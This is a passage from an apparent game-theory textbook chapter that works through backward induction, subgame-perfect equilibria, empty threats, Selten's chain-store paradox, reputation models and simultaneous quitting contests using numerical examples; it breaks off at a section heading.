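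At the last node, player 2 can stop and take the larger payoff, or continue and take the smaller payoff after both have risen by *c*. Compared with the current smaller payoff, stopping adds 1 and continuing adds *c*. When *c* is 0.8, stopping gives 5 and continuing gives 4.8, so player 2 stops. Each earlier player faces the same comparison of 1 with 0.8, so everyone stops.

When *c* is 1.5, player 2 continues at the last node, since 9 is better than 8.5. Player 1 therefore continues at the fifth node, which leads to 10 instead of 7. The advantage of continuing is even greater at earlier nodes, so the game reaches (10, 9). The total grows with every continuation in both games, so we can't predict from a growing total whether the players will quit. In a linear game, everyone continues if *c* is greater than 1 and everyone stops if it is less than 1.

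### Ties

Suppose Bob benefits more from what he learns from the design if he leaves straight away, so the payoffs are (−2, 3) when he quits. The sale price is back at 3, so Ann will launch if she gets the prototype. Bob now gets 3 whether he builds or quits, so backward induction doesn't determine which he will choose.

Bob gets 3 whether he builds or quits, so we solve the rest of the tree once for each choice. If he builds, his node has the value (4, 3), so Ann pays for the design and the result is (4, 3). If he quits, his node has the value (−2, 3), so Ann quits at the start and the result is (0, 0). Both pairs of strategies are subgame-perfect equilibria.

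Bob is indifferent between his options when his turn comes, but he gets 3 in one solution and 0 in the other because Ann's first move depends on what she expects him to do. He may also randomise. If he builds with probability *q*, Ann's expected payoff from paying for the design is 4*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 6*q* − 2. She pays if *q* is more than one third and quits if it is less.

A tie can also make very little difference. In the ultimatum game, one player claims a percentage of a sum and the other accepts or rejects the division. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Apt and Simon solve a version in which claims are whole percentages. The second player is indifferent only when the first claims 100 per cent, so the first claims 100 if the second would accept that and 99 otherwise.

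With several ties, we have to follow every combination of tied choices. Osborne solves a game with four decision nodes in which two ties lead to six solutions. In a linear centipede game with *c* exactly 1, the last player is indifferent, and each earlier player is indifferent if the next one will stop. If we follow all the branches in the six-move version, we find a solution for each of the seven ends.

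Apt and Simon prove that running backward induction in every possible way produces all the subgame-perfect equilibria in pure strategies and nothing else.

The solution is unique if there are no ties. Apt and Simon require that, at each decision node, no two ends the game can still reach give the player who moves there the same payoff. The proof again works up from shorter games. If each smaller game after the first move has only one solution, these solutions lead to different ends. The first mover's payoffs at those ends differ, so only one first move is best.

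The original Ann and Bob game meets the condition. Ann's payoffs are 0, −2, 1 and 4, and Bob's possible payoffs once he has the design are 1, −1 and 3. His payoff if Ann quits at the start does not matter, because he never gets to choose in that case. The condition guarantees a unique solution, but a game that fails it can still have one. If Bob's payoff from exiting were −1, the same as when Ann sells, he would still compare −1 with 3 and build.

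Apt and Simon show that ties also leave the payoffs the same in every solution if any two ends that are equally good for one player are equally good for all the others. Chess is an example, because two ends that are equally good for White are equally good for Black. Choosing between equally good moves therefore cannot change the result under perfect play. Ann and Bob's game lacks this property, since Bob's choice between two equally good moves changes Ann's payoff by 6.

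### Adding a chance node

Now suppose that a launch fails with probability *f* instead of always succeeding. If it fails, Ann loses another 1 and Bob another 2, which leaves each with −3. The other payoffs are the same as at the start, so Bob again gets 1 if he exits.

```
Ann ── Spend 2 ──> Bob ── Spend 2 ──> Ann ── Launch ──> Chance ── 1 − f ──> (4, 3)
│                  │                  │                 │
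Quit               Quit               Sell and quit     f
│                  │                  │                 │
(0, 0)             (−2, 1)            (1, −1)           (−3, −3)
```

We first replace the chance node with each player's average payoff, weighted by the probabilities:

- For Ann, 4(1 − *f*) − 3*f* = 4 − 7*f*.
- For Bob, 3(1 − *f*) − 3*f* = 3 − 6*f*.

We then solve the tree as before. Ann prefers launching to selling if 4 − 7*f* is greater than 1, that is, if *f* is less than 3/7, or about 0.43. If Bob expects her to launch, he builds if 3 − 6*f* is greater than 1, which requires *f* to be less than 1/3. If *f* is above 1/3, Bob would quit, so Ann never pays for the design and the project collapses.

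| Chance of failure | Value of launching | Ann's last choice | Bob's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (2.6, 1.8) | Launch | Build | (2.6, 1.8) |
| 0.4 | (1.2, 0.6) | Launch | Quit | (0, 0) |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | Sell | Quit | (0, 0) |

At 0.4, Ann would still launch if she had the prototype, gaining 1.2 on average. Bob would gain only 0.6 on average from building, less than the 1 he gets by leaving, so the risk to him stops the project. We would miss this if we replaced the chance node with its most likely outcome. At 0.4 that outcome is still success, so we would write (4, 3) beside the node and wrongly conclude that Bob builds.

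The payoffs here are utilities, so if Bob particularly feared the loss, his payoff at the failed launch would be lower and the project would collapse at a smaller value of *f*.

### Checking a proposed solution

We can test a proposed set of strategies without solving the whole tree again. At each decision node, we change only the choice made there and check whether the player who moves would then get more from that node onwards. If no single change helps at any node, the strategies are a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Apt and Simon call this the one deviation property.

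In the game from *Checkmate*, the proposal that both players always continue passes the test at the first five nodes. At the fifth, for example, player 1 gets 256 by continuing and would get 64 by stopping. The proposal fails at the sixth, where player 2 gets 64 by continuing and would get 128 by stopping. Once we correct that choice, the fifth node fails too, because continuing there now gives player 1 only 32. Correcting the choices one at a time takes us back to the first node, just as in backward induction.

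A player whose choices pass this test also cannot gain by changing several of them together. In any combination of changes, the last one along a path of play is a single change from that node onwards, because no other changes follow it. The test has already shown that such a change does not help, so undoing it leaves the player no worse off. The same then applies to the change before it, and so on until none are left. This argument relies on there being a last change, so games without a last move need separate treatment.

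The test must also cover nodes that the proposed strategies never reach. In the entry game, the proposal that the challenger stays out and the incumbent would fight entry passes at the challenger's node. It fails at the incumbent's node, where the incumbent gets 2 from cooperating and 0 from fighting.

### Larger trees

*The gtree Package* describes an R package by Sebastian Kranz for trees too large to solve by hand. The user lists the stages of a game, and the package builds the tree and passes it to Gambit to solve. The chapter also includes a short solver that needs neither program. When a player has several equally good options, this solver keeps only the first. For Bob's tie, it would report either (4, 3) or (0, 0), depending on which of Bob's options the user listed first, and would not indicate that another solution exists.

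Some trees are too large for any computer to search completely. Etessami estimates that a chess tree with 200 moves and about five options per move has 5^200 nodes, or roughly a 1 followed by 140 zeros. Chess programs therefore look ahead only a limited number of moves and estimate how good the resulting positions are. They also skip any branch that can no longer affect the choice, a method called alpha-beta pruning.

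A large tree can be easy to solve if many of its nodes represent the same situation. Levitt and colleagues describe a game called Race to 100, in which two players take turns adding a whole number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins. There are more than 10^29 possible plays, but only the current total matters, so there are 100 situations to solve. A player who reaches 90 will win, because the opponent must move to a total from 91 to 99, and the player can then reach 100 in one move. By the same reasoning, reaching 80 guarantees reaching 90, and so on down to 10. The first player cannot reach 10 in one move, so the second player can always win. If the players may also add 10, the winning totals become 89, 78, 67 and so on down to 1, and the first player wins by starting with 1.

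## Reading the solution: plans, threats and the path of play

Backward induction records a choice at every decision node, but play passes through only some of those nodes. For example, when the buyer offers Ann 7 for the prototype, she drops the idea at the start because Bob would leave after seeing a design and she would sell a finished prototype. Both of these later choices are part of the solution, although play never reaches them. Someone who saw only that Ann quit could not tell whether the product was worthless or a tempting offer had ruined a good project.

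Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, distinguishes an equilibrium, which includes the players' responses to moves that nobody makes, from the equilibrium path, the sequence of moves they actually make. One of his examples is the nuisance suit, a lawsuit with little chance of success that a plaintiff might bring in the hope of a settlement. The plaintiff decides whether to sue and, if so, demands a sum to settle. If the defendant refuses, the plaintiff either gives up or goes to trial.

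Suppose that suing costs the plaintiff 1, a trial costs each side another 10, and the plaintiff has a 10 per cent chance of winning 50 at trial, which is worth 5 on average. If the defendant refuses to settle, the plaintiff gets −1 by giving up and expects −1 − 10 + 5 = −6 from a trial, so the plaintiff gives up. The defendant foresees this and refuses to pay anything. Suing would therefore cost 1 and bring in nothing, so the plaintiff does not sue. The solution specifies four choices, but play reaches only the first, the plaintiff's decision not to sue.

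Now suppose the plaintiff pays the lawyer's 10 when filing the suit, with no refund. Giving up after a refusal now yields −11, while a trial still yields −6, so the plaintiff would go to trial. A trial would cost the defendant 15 on average, 5 in damages and 10 in costs, so the defendant accepts a demand for 15. The plaintiff ends up with 15 − 11 = 4 and therefore sues. Neither version leads to a trial, but whether the plaintiff would go to trial after a refusal determines whether there is a lawsuit.

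### Full strategies and plans

Writing S for stop and C for continue, we can group player 1's eight strategies in the six-move centipede game by their effect on play:

| What player 1 does | Full strategies |
|---|---|
| Stops at the first opportunity | SSS, SSC, SCS, SCC |
| Stops at the second | CSS, CSC |
| Stops at the third | CCS |
| Never stops | CCC |

Strategies in the same row lead to the same end whatever player 2 does. Each row is a reduced strategy, which leaves out choices at nodes that the player's own earlier choices make unreachable. In a quitting game, a player with *m* decision nodes has 2 to the power *m* full strategies but only *m* + 1 reduced ones. Ten nodes give 1,024 full strategies and 11 reduced ones.

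The full list is still useful because player 2, at the second node, has to predict what player 1 would do at the third. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest reading the middle letter of SCC as player 2's belief about that choice. Player 2 expects player 1 to continue under SCC and to stop under SSS. Player 1 stops at once in both cases, but player 2 has a different reason for acting at the second node. Reduced strategies omit that belief, so we can use them to find Nash equilibria but not to check subgame perfection.

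### Writing the tree as a table

To turn a tree into a table, list one player's strategies as rows and the other's as columns. Then follow each pair of strategies through the tree and write the payoffs from the end it reaches in the corresponding cell. The six-move game needs 64 cells with full strategies and 16 with reduced ones. In the smaller table, the labels give the opportunity at which each player stops, and player 1's payoff comes first:

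| Player 1 \ Player 2 | First | Second | Third | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Second | −1, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Third | −1, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Never | −1, 2 | 0, 3 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

A cell is a Nash equilibrium if it has player 1's highest payoff in its column and player 2's highest payoff in its row. In the first column, player 1 does best by stopping at once, which is the top row. In the other columns, player 1's highest payoffs are 1, 2 and 3, on the diagonal. Player 2's highest payoffs in the lower three rows are 2, 3 and 4, each one column to the left of the diagonal. Player 2 gets 0 everywhere in the top row, so every cell there ties for player 2's highest payoff. Only the top left cell meets both conditions.

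### An empty threat

The entry game fits in a table of four cells, with the challenger's payoff first:

| Challenger \ Incumbent | Fight | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| In | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Out | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |

One Nash equilibrium is (In, Cooperate). The challenger's payoff would drop from 2 to 1 if it stayed out, and the incumbent's would drop from 2 to 0 if it fought. The other equilibrium is (Out, Fight). Because the incumbent plans to fight, the challenger's payoff would drop from 1 to 0 if it entered. The incumbent gets 5 when the challenger stays out, whatever it had planned, so it cannot gain by changing its plan.

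In the second equilibrium, the challenger stays out because the incumbent plans to fight entry, so the fight never happens. The threat is empty because the incumbent would do better to cooperate if the challenger did enter. Subgame perfection requires the incumbent to choose its best action in the subgame after In, which rules out this equilibrium and leaves only (In, Cooperate).

Selten introduced this requirement in 1965 and renamed it in 1975. According to Econlib, he later wrote that he had not expected people to cite the 1965 paper almost entirely for this definition. The 1975 paper, *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept*, calls the table inadequate for studying subgame perfection, since a table does not show subgames.

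Warning the challenger would not help the incumbent, because, as Rasmusen points out, the challenger would ignore the warning. If we instead add an earlier move in which the incumbent makes a binding commitment to fight, the challenger gets 0 from entering and 1 from staying out, so it stays out. The incumbent then gets 5 instead of 2, so the ability to commit is worth 3 to it. Rasmusen recommends adding such a move rather than accepting equilibria with empty threats, because the modeller can then specify which actions a player can commit to.

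He also observes that (Out, Fight) depends on the incumbent being certain that nobody will enter. If the challenger entered by mistake with probability 0.01, planning to fight rather than cooperate would lower the incumbent's average payoff by 0.01 × 2 = 0.02.

Empty threats can support many outcomes. In a version of the ultimatum game from Osborne and Rubinstein, player 1 proposes how to divide two indivisible units of a good. Each of the three possible divisions is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, and so is disagreement. For instance, if player 2 plans to refuse anything less than both units, player 1 can do no better than offer both. This threat is empty because player 2 would prefer one unit to nothing. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, either player 1 keeps both units or each player gets one.

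When players lack perfect information, the result can depend on how the modeller draws the tree. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Subgame-Perfect Nash Equilibrium*, player 1 can leave, for payoffs of (2, 6), or stay. If player 1 stays, the two players choose simultaneously:

| Player 1 \ Player 2 | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0, 1 | 3, 2 |
| B | −1, 3 | 1, 5 |

T is always better than B for player 1, and R is always better than L for player 2. Staying therefore leads to (3, 2), so player 1 stays. In another Nash equilibrium, player 1 leaves because player 2 plans to choose L, but subgame perfection rules this out. If we redraw the tree so that player 1 chooses between leaving, T and B in a single move, the players face essentially the same decisions, but the equilibrium with the empty threat becomes subgame perfect. This is because player 2 still cannot tell T from B, so the only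 subgame is the whole game. With perfect information, every decision node starts a subgame, so subgame perfection tests every threat.

### Why the centipede game ends at once in every Nash equilibrium

Subgame perfection removes one of the two Nash equilibrium outcomes in the entry game. It removes none in the centipede game, because player 1 stops at the first node in every Nash equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this for their version, and the argument works for any game with the two properties that define a centipede game.

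Consider any pair of strategies that does not end the game at the first node.

1. If nobody ever stops, the last player can gain by stopping at the last node.
2. If a player stops at a later node, the player who moved just before could have gained by stopping first. For example, if player 1 stops at the fifth node, player 2 gets 2. Player 2 would have got 3 by stopping at the fourth.

In both cases one player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair is not a Nash equilibrium. Any equilibrium must therefore end at the first node, and backward induction shows that at least one exists.

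Randomising does not change the result. Suppose the players sometimes get past the first node, and take the latest outcome they reach with positive probability. If it is the outcome where everyone continues, the last player sometimes continues at a node where stopping pays more. If it is an exit, the player at that node always stops when play gets there, since otherwise play would sometimes go further. The player just before sometimes continues to that node, but would do better to stop. Rosenthal reports the same result for a ten-move quitting game of his own.

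Nash equilibria can still differ in the choices that are never reached. In the six-move game, player 2 must plan to stop at the second node, because otherwise player 1 could get 1 instead of 0 by continuing at the first node and stopping at the third. Every later choice can be either stop or continue, so each player has four equilibrium strategies, all beginning with S, and 16 of the 64 strategy pairs are Nash equilibria. Only the pair in which both players stop at every node is subgame-perfect.

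In one of the other 15, both players use SCC. Player 2 plans to stop at the second node for a payoff of 2. But player 1 would continue at the third node, so player 2 could get 3 by continuing at the second and stopping at the fourth. Player 2's plan is a mistake in that subgame, but it doesn't lower player 2's payoff because player 1 has already stopped.

Allowing empty threats therefore does not change the prediction of an immediate exit. A critic who finds that prediction implausible has to question the assumption behind Nash equilibrium itself, that each player's strategy is a best response to what the other will actually do.

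### Selten's chain-store game

The threat to fight looks more convincing if the incumbent has many markets to protect. In Selten's chain-store game, a chain has stores in 20 towns and faces one challenger in each, one town at a time, and everyone sees the earlier moves. The payoffs in each town are those of the entry game, and the chain's payoff is the sum over all 20.

Play moves on to the next town whatever happens, so this is not a quitting game. Each of the 20 towns has three possible outcomes, so the tree has 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, endpoints. The chain store has about 1.7 billion decision nodes, and its strategy must specify a choice at each one.

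Backward induction still gives a simple solution. In the last town, the chain store has no later challengers to deter, so it cooperates, and the challenger enters. In the nineteenth town, fighting would lower the store's payoff by 2 and could not affect what happens in the twentieth, so the store cooperates there too, and that challenger enters. The same reasoning applies back to the first town. All 20 challengers enter, and the chain store collects 20 × 2 = 40. If they had all stayed out, it would have collected 20 × 5 = 100.

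The solution also covers the case where the chain store has fought in each of the first 19 towns, and even then the last challenger would enter and expect cooperation. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, stress how odd this is, because no amount of fighting makes the challengers doubt that the next response will be peaceful.

In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten accepted the reasoning but doubted that well-informed players would follow it. It seems more natural for the store to fight early entrants to deter later ones. In an example from Trockel's *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (1986), the store fights the first seven challengers and the next nine stay out. It collects 9 × 5 = 45 from those 16 towns, already more than the 40 it would get by cooperating everywhere. If fighting deterred everyone afterwards, the store could fight in 11 towns and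 still earn more than by cooperating.

Selten thought that explaining such behaviour required a theory of limited rationality. He proposed that people make decisions at three levels, so someone may understand the backward-induction solution and still not act on it.

### A small doubt about the chain store

Other theorists kept the players fully rational but changed what they know. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, suppose the challengers are slightly unsure of the chain store's payoffs. The store is probably weak, meaning it has Selten's payoffs, but there is a small chance that it is strong and prefers fighting to cooperating even in a single town. The store knows which type it is.

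A strong store always fights, so a store that cooperates once reveals that it is weak. Selten's argument then applies, and all the later challengers enter. Fighting lowers a weak store's payoff by 2, while each later challenger that stays out raises it by 3. With enough towns left, a weak store would therefore fight to look strong. The challengers know this and stay out.

Selten's payoffs fit this model after rescaling, so we can use the formulas of Kreps and Wilson for the 20 towns. If the chance that the store is strong is 0.1 at the start, they give:

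| Town | Chance that a weak store would fight | Overall chance of a fight after entry | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 1 | 1 | Stays out |
| 17 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Stays out |
| 18 | 0.33 | 0.40 | Enters |

A challenger gains 1 by entering if the store cooperates and loses 1 if the store fights, so it prefers to enter only if the chance of a fight is below 0.5. In town 18, a fight raises the probability that the store is strong from 0.1 to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. At that probability the next challenger is indifferent, and in equilibrium it stays out with probability 2/3. This gives a weak store an expected gain of 2/3 × 3 = 2, which equals what it loses by fighting, so it is willing to randomise between fighting and cooperating.

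The first 17 challengers stay out, and a weak store expects a total of 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. If the initial chance is one in a thousand, the first 11 stay out and the expected total is 73. No fight happens in those early towns in either case, so a record of play would not show why the challengers stayed away.

Testing subgames is not enough because the challengers cannot tell the two types of store apart. Kreps and Wilson therefore use sequential equilibrium, which also specifies what each player believes about earlier moves, including chance's choice of the store's type. Every choice must be best given those beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by the rules of probability wherever those rules apply. Some sequential equilibria lead to a different path of play, but only if challengers believe that a store that fights is less likely to be strong. If we exclude such beliefs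 and borderline starting probabilities, the path of play is unique.

In the main model of Milgrom and Roberts, the challengers instead think the store may follow a fixed rule, such as always fighting. If a challenger gets 0 when the store fights, 1 when it shares the market, and at least 0.75 by staying out, then a store that fights every entrant will face only a limited number of them, however many towns there are. The limit is four if the challengers initially give the always-fight rule a chance of about one in a thousand, nine for one in a million, and 14 for one in a billion.

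The doubt need not even concern the store's payoffs directly. In another example from the same paper, two challengers face an incumbent that gets 0 from sharing a market, −0.2 from fighting and 1 if the challenger stays out. There are three equally likely cases:

- The incumbent is a predator that always fights, and the second challenger cannot tell this from the next case.
- The incumbent is ordinary, and the second challenger does not know it.
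- The incumbent is ordinary, and the second challenger knows it.

The first challenger knows which case applies. The incumbent knows its own type but not what the second challenger knows.

If an ordinary incumbent shares the first market, it reveals its type, the second challenger enters, and the incumbent gets 0 in total. If it fights, it loses 0.2, but an uninformed second challenger still thinks it may be a predator. Entering would give that challenger 0.5 on average, less than the 0.8 it gets elsewhere, so it stays out. The incumbent sees an even chance that the second challenger is uninformed and will stay out, so fighting gives it −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 on average. It would therefore fight, so the first challenger stays out. The threat works even in the third case, where all three firms know that the incumbent is ordinary, because the incumbent does not know that the second challenger knows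 this.

These models explain why a real chain store might deter entry, since real challengers are rarely certain of a rival's payoffs. Trockel objects that they leave Selten's original puzzle unsolved, because Selten assumed no such doubt. In Trockel's solution, the store chooses its response in each town before it learns whether the challenger has entered. Deterrence can then be a sequential equilibrium without any doubt about payoffs. But in Selten's tree the store can reconsider after entry, which is why its threat is empty, and Trockel's solution removes that chance.

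The results also depend on which doubt the modeller chooses. Kreps and Wilson suspected that the right small doubt could produce almost any result, and noted that game theory does not help in choosing it. Anyone who uses a reputation model to predict deterrence therefore needs separate evidence that challengers believe the incumbent might really want to fight.

### Reporting a result

A report of a solution should give the full strategies, the path of play, the payoffs and the unreached choice that the path depends on. You can find that choice by changing one unreached choice at a time, solving the earlier nodes again and checking whether the path changes. For instance, if Ann would launch instead of selling for 7, Bob would build and Ann would pay for the design.

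| Game | Strategies | Path | Payoffs | Deciding unreached choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob, sale at 7 | Ann quits, but would sell a prototype; Bob would quit | Ann quits | (0, 0) | Ann would sell, for 5 instead of 4 |
| Nuisance suit, lawyer paid only for a trial | Plaintiff does not sue, and would give up after a refusal; defendant would refuse any demand | No suit | (0, 0) | Plaintiff would give up, for −1 instead of −6 |
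| Six-move centipede game | Both players stop at every node | Player 1 stops | (0, 0) | Player 2 would stop at the second node, for 2 instead of 1 |
| Chain-store game | Every challenger enters and the store always cooperates, whatever has happened before | 20 entries, no fights | 40 for the store, 2 for each challenger | The next challenger would enter even after a fight |

Including the payoffs behind the deciding choice lets a reader see how easily that choice could change. Ann prefers selling by only 1, so she would launch if the buyer offered less than 6. If the deciding choice is a tie, the report should give the solution for each way of breaking the tie.

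In the entry game, (In, Cooperate) reaches both decision nodes, so there is no unreached choice to report. It still helps to mention (Out, Fight) and explain that it fails because the incumbent can reconsider after entry. A reader who knows that the incumbent has signed a binding contract to match any rival's price will then see that the tree needs another move.

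## When a quitting option yields a single prediction

A quitting option doesn't make a game finite, because players may never use it. Suppose two firms are in a price war and either can pull out at the end of any month. If nothing else would stop the war, the tree has an exit at every node but no last node from which to start backward induction. Even a finite game with quitting options can have several solutions.

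Three conditions together guarantee a single solution:

- The game has a finite horizon, so there is always a last move.
- Players move one at a time and see every earlier move.
- No player faces a tie.

Ann and Bob's original game meets all three conditions. When Bob was indifferent between building and leaving, the game had two solutions, even though it still had a last move and the players saw everything. Simultaneous moves can also lead to several solutions, and a game without a last move may have several or none. Failing a condition is a reason to look for more than one solution, though the game may still have just one.

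### Fighting or quitting at the same time

In *Game Theory for Strategic Advantage*, Bonatti describes two teams competing for a presentation slot worth $10 to each. They choose simultaneously whether to fight or quit. If one team quits, the other presents, and if both quit, neither does. If both fight, each pays $5 and they choose again. In the two-round version, the contest ends without a winner if both teams fight in both rounds.

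This is the second round, leaving out the 5 dollars that each team has already paid:

```
A ─┬─ Fight ──> B ─┬─ Fight ──> (−5, −5)
   │            :  └─ Quit ───> (10, 0)
   │            :
   └─ Quit ───> B ─┬─ Fight ──> (0, 10)
                :  └─ Quit ───> (0, 0)
```

The drawing has to show one team moving first, although both choose at the same time. The dotted line joins B's two nodes into an information set. B cannot tell the nodes apart, so its strategy must specify the same choice at both. No subgame can start at either node, because B would then know what A had done. The two-round contest has only two subgames, the whole game and the second round.

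With backward induction, we would pick B's best option at each node. B would quit at the upper node, where fighting gives it −5, and fight at the lower one, where fighting gives it 10. But B has to make one choice for both nodes, so it needs a belief about A. If B thinks A will fight with probability *p*, fighting gives B an average of −5*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 15*p*. Quitting gives it 0, so B should fight if *p* is less than 2/3.

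Sometimes a player's best move does not depend on what that player believes about earlier moves. In an example from Slantchev, player 1 can end the game at once for (1, 3) or choose U or M. Player 2 learns only that the game has not ended, and then chooses L or R. After U, L leads to (2, 1) and R to (0, 0). After M, L leads to (0, 2) and R to (0, 1). Player 2 gets 1 more from L in both cases, so L is best whether player 2 believes player 1 chose U or M. Player 1 therefore chooses U, and the result is (2, 1).

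The contest has no such easy answer. We have to find every Nash equilibrium of the second round, and then solve the first round once for each of them. The second round has these payoffs, with A's first:

| A \ B | Fight | Quit |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | −5, −5 | 10, 0 |
| Quit | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

There are two equilibria in pure strategies, one where A fights and B quits, and one where B fights and A quits. In a third, both teams randomise. A will randomise only if fighting and quitting give it the same average payoff. For a prize *v* and a cost *c*, B must therefore fight with a probability *p* that satisfies

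−*cp* + *v*(1 − *p*) = 0, so *p* = *v*/(*v* + *c*).

With these numbers, *p* is 10/15, or 2/3. The same calculation for B shows that A must also fight with probability 2/3. Each team gets 0 on average, as it would by quitting.

The first round has the same grid except in the top left cell, where each team pays 5 and goes on to the second round. If both expect A to win the second round, the cell becomes (5, −5). Whatever B does, A then does better by fighting, so B quits at once. If both expect B to win the second round, A quits at once. If both expect to randomise in the second round, that round is worth 0 to each, and the cell stays at (−5, −5). The first round then has the same three equilibria as the second.

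| Second round, if they reach it | First round | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| A fights, B quits | A fights, B quits | (10, 0) |
| B fights, A quits | B fights, A quits | (0, 10) |
| Each fights with probability 2/3 | A fights, B quits | (10, 0) |
| Each fights with probability 2/3 | B fights, A quits | (0, 10) |
| Each fights with probability 2/3 | Each fights with probability 2/3 | (0, 0) |

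This short, finite game therefore has five subgame-perfect equilibria. It has more than one because the teams choose at the same time. If B saw A's choice before making its own in each round, the only solution would be for A to fight and B to quit. The multiple equilibria don't arise because each team gets 0 from quitting whatever the other does. If each team got 1 when both quit, it would still be an equilibrium for either team to fight while the other quit.

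The contest has more equilibria when a fight costs more than the prize is worth. *Game Theory Assignment 2 Solution* solves this case and lists nine. Suppose a fight costs 15 and both teams expect A to win the second round. Fighting to get there would leave A with 10 − 15 = −5, so A would rather quit in the first round if it expects B to fight. B can therefore win in the first round even though both teams know that A would win the second.

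If the teams randomise in both rounds of the original contest, they reach the second round with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the contest ends without a winner about 36 per cent of the time. On average, each team wins 3.21 dollars and spends the same amount fighting, so its average net gain is zero. Bonatti derives a testable prediction from this equilibrium that the chance of a contest ending in the next period should not depend on how long it has lasted, because the players cannot recover what they have spent. For example, a patent lawsuit should be no more likely to settle in its third year than in its first.

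In the mixed equilibrium, a team that values the slot more than its rival quits more often. Suppose the slot is worth 20 to A and still 10 to B. B must now fight with probability 20/25 = 0.8 to keep A indifferent, while A still fights with probability 2/3. This odd result is a reason to be careful about using the mixed equilibrium as a prediction, even though it treats two identical teams alike and the pure equilibria do not.

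### Leaving or entering a coordination game

Suppose player 1 can leave for a payoff of 2, which gives player 2 nothing, or enter a game where she and player 2 choose X or Y at the same time:

| Player 1 \ Player 2 | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Y | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Both players want to make the same choice, but player 1 prefers X and player 2 prefers Y. The game after entry has three equilibria. They can both choose X, both choose Y, or randomise, with player 1 choosing X with probability 3/4 and player 2 choosing it with probability 1/4. When they randomise, each gets 0.75 on average.

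Player 1 should enter if both players would then choose X, since she would get 3 instead of the 2 she gets by leaving. If they would both choose Y or randomise, she should leave. The whole game therefore has three subgame-perfect equilibria, and player 1 leaves in some but not in others, so we can't tell from subgame perfection alone whether she will leave.

The answer is clearer for other exit payoffs. If leaving paid more than 3, she would leave in every equilibrium. If it paid less than 0.75, she would always enter, but we still would not know what happened next. *Game Theory Assignment 2 Solution* includes a similar problem, in which Alice can stay at home for 0.75 or go out with Bob. If they both choose the opera, she gets *k* and he gets 1, and if they both choose the film, she gets 1 and he gets 2. Otherwise they get nothing. Her payoffs in the three equilibria after going out are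 *k*, 1 and *k*/(*k* + 1), so she goes out in every solution if *k* is greater than 3. (The answer sheet also includes *k* = 3, but she is then indifferent if they would randomise, so she might stay at home.)

Some game theorists think that player 2 can learn from player 1's decision to enter. Entering and then choosing Y would give her at most 1, and she has just turned down 2. Entering makes sense for her only if she thinks he will choose X with probability above 2/3, in which case she will choose X too. So when player 2 sees her enter, he should choose X. She can foresee this, so she enters and gets 3. This is forward induction, which means using a player's earlier moves to predict their later ones, and here it leaves only one of the three equilibria.

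The objection is that player 1 may have entered by mistake. Suppose both players expected to choose Y after entry, so she should have left. If she enters anyway, player 2 may think it was a mistake and still expect her to choose Y, in which case Y remains his best choice. Subgame perfection allows this because it treats the game after entry as a game in its own right, however the players got there. Forward induction requires player 2 to find a reason for her move, but he can't tell from the payoffs alone whether there was one.

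Forward induction can also lead to odd conclusions. An example is a version of the game in which player 1 cannot exit but can publicly destroy 1 unit of her own payoff before the players choose.

1. If she destroys 1 and then chooses Y, she gets at most 0. She could do better by destroying nothing and choosing X with probability 1/4, which gives her 0.75 on average whatever he does.
2. So if she does destroy 1, player 2 should expect X and choose it himself, which leaves her with 3 − 1 = 2.
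3. Now suppose she destroys nothing. Choosing Y would give her at most 1, although she could have had 2 by destroying 1. Player 2 should therefore expect X in this case as well.

She ends up with 3 without destroying anything, simply because she could have. Some people accept this conclusion, while others think it shows that player 2 is reading too much into her moves.

### Taking turns without a last move

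Two business partners take turns deciding whether to dissolve their partnership. Dissolving it costs the partner who does so 1 and the other partner 2. If neither ever does, both get 0. Flesch, Kuipers and colleagues (2013), in *Subgame-perfection in free transition games*, use these payoffs in an example:

```
1 ── C ──> 2 ── C ──> 1 ── C ──> 2 ── C ──> ...
│          │          │          │
Q          Q          Q          Q
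│          │          │          │
(−1, −2)   (−2, −1)   (−1, −2)   (−2, −1)
```

In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, neither partner ever quits. Each gets 0, the highest payoff possible in this game. In another, both quit at every opportunity, because a partner who expects the other to quit next turn loses 1 by quitting now and 2 by waiting. Flesch and colleagues consider never quitting the more natural solution, but subgame perfection allows both.

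In an endless game, we have to check whether a player can gain by never following the plan, as well as by departing from it once. Suppose one person can quit for −1 at every turn, gets 0 by never quitting, and plans always to quit. Continuing just once doesn't help, because it only postpones the loss of 1, but continuing forever avoids the loss. In the partnership, a partner who never quit would lose 2 when the other quit at the next turn, so the plan to quit at every opportunity passes this check. As Flesch and colleagues explain, the extra check is unnecessary in games like this one if no exit gives anyone less than 0, since nobody can then gain by making the game go on forever.

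Now suppose the partnership agreement expires after 100 turns, with 0 for both partners if neither has quit. The partner with the last turn loses 1 by quitting and nothing by continuing, so they continue. The partner with the turn before can therefore also get 0 by continuing, and so on back to the first turn. The only solution is never to quit, and the same is true for any other fixed number of turns.

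The solution in which both partners always quit therefore exists only if the game has no final date. A modeller who adds a distant final date just to make the game solvable would miss this solution. If the real partners have no such date in mind, the model would rule out a breakup that could happen because each expects the other to quit.

### A game with only an approximate solution

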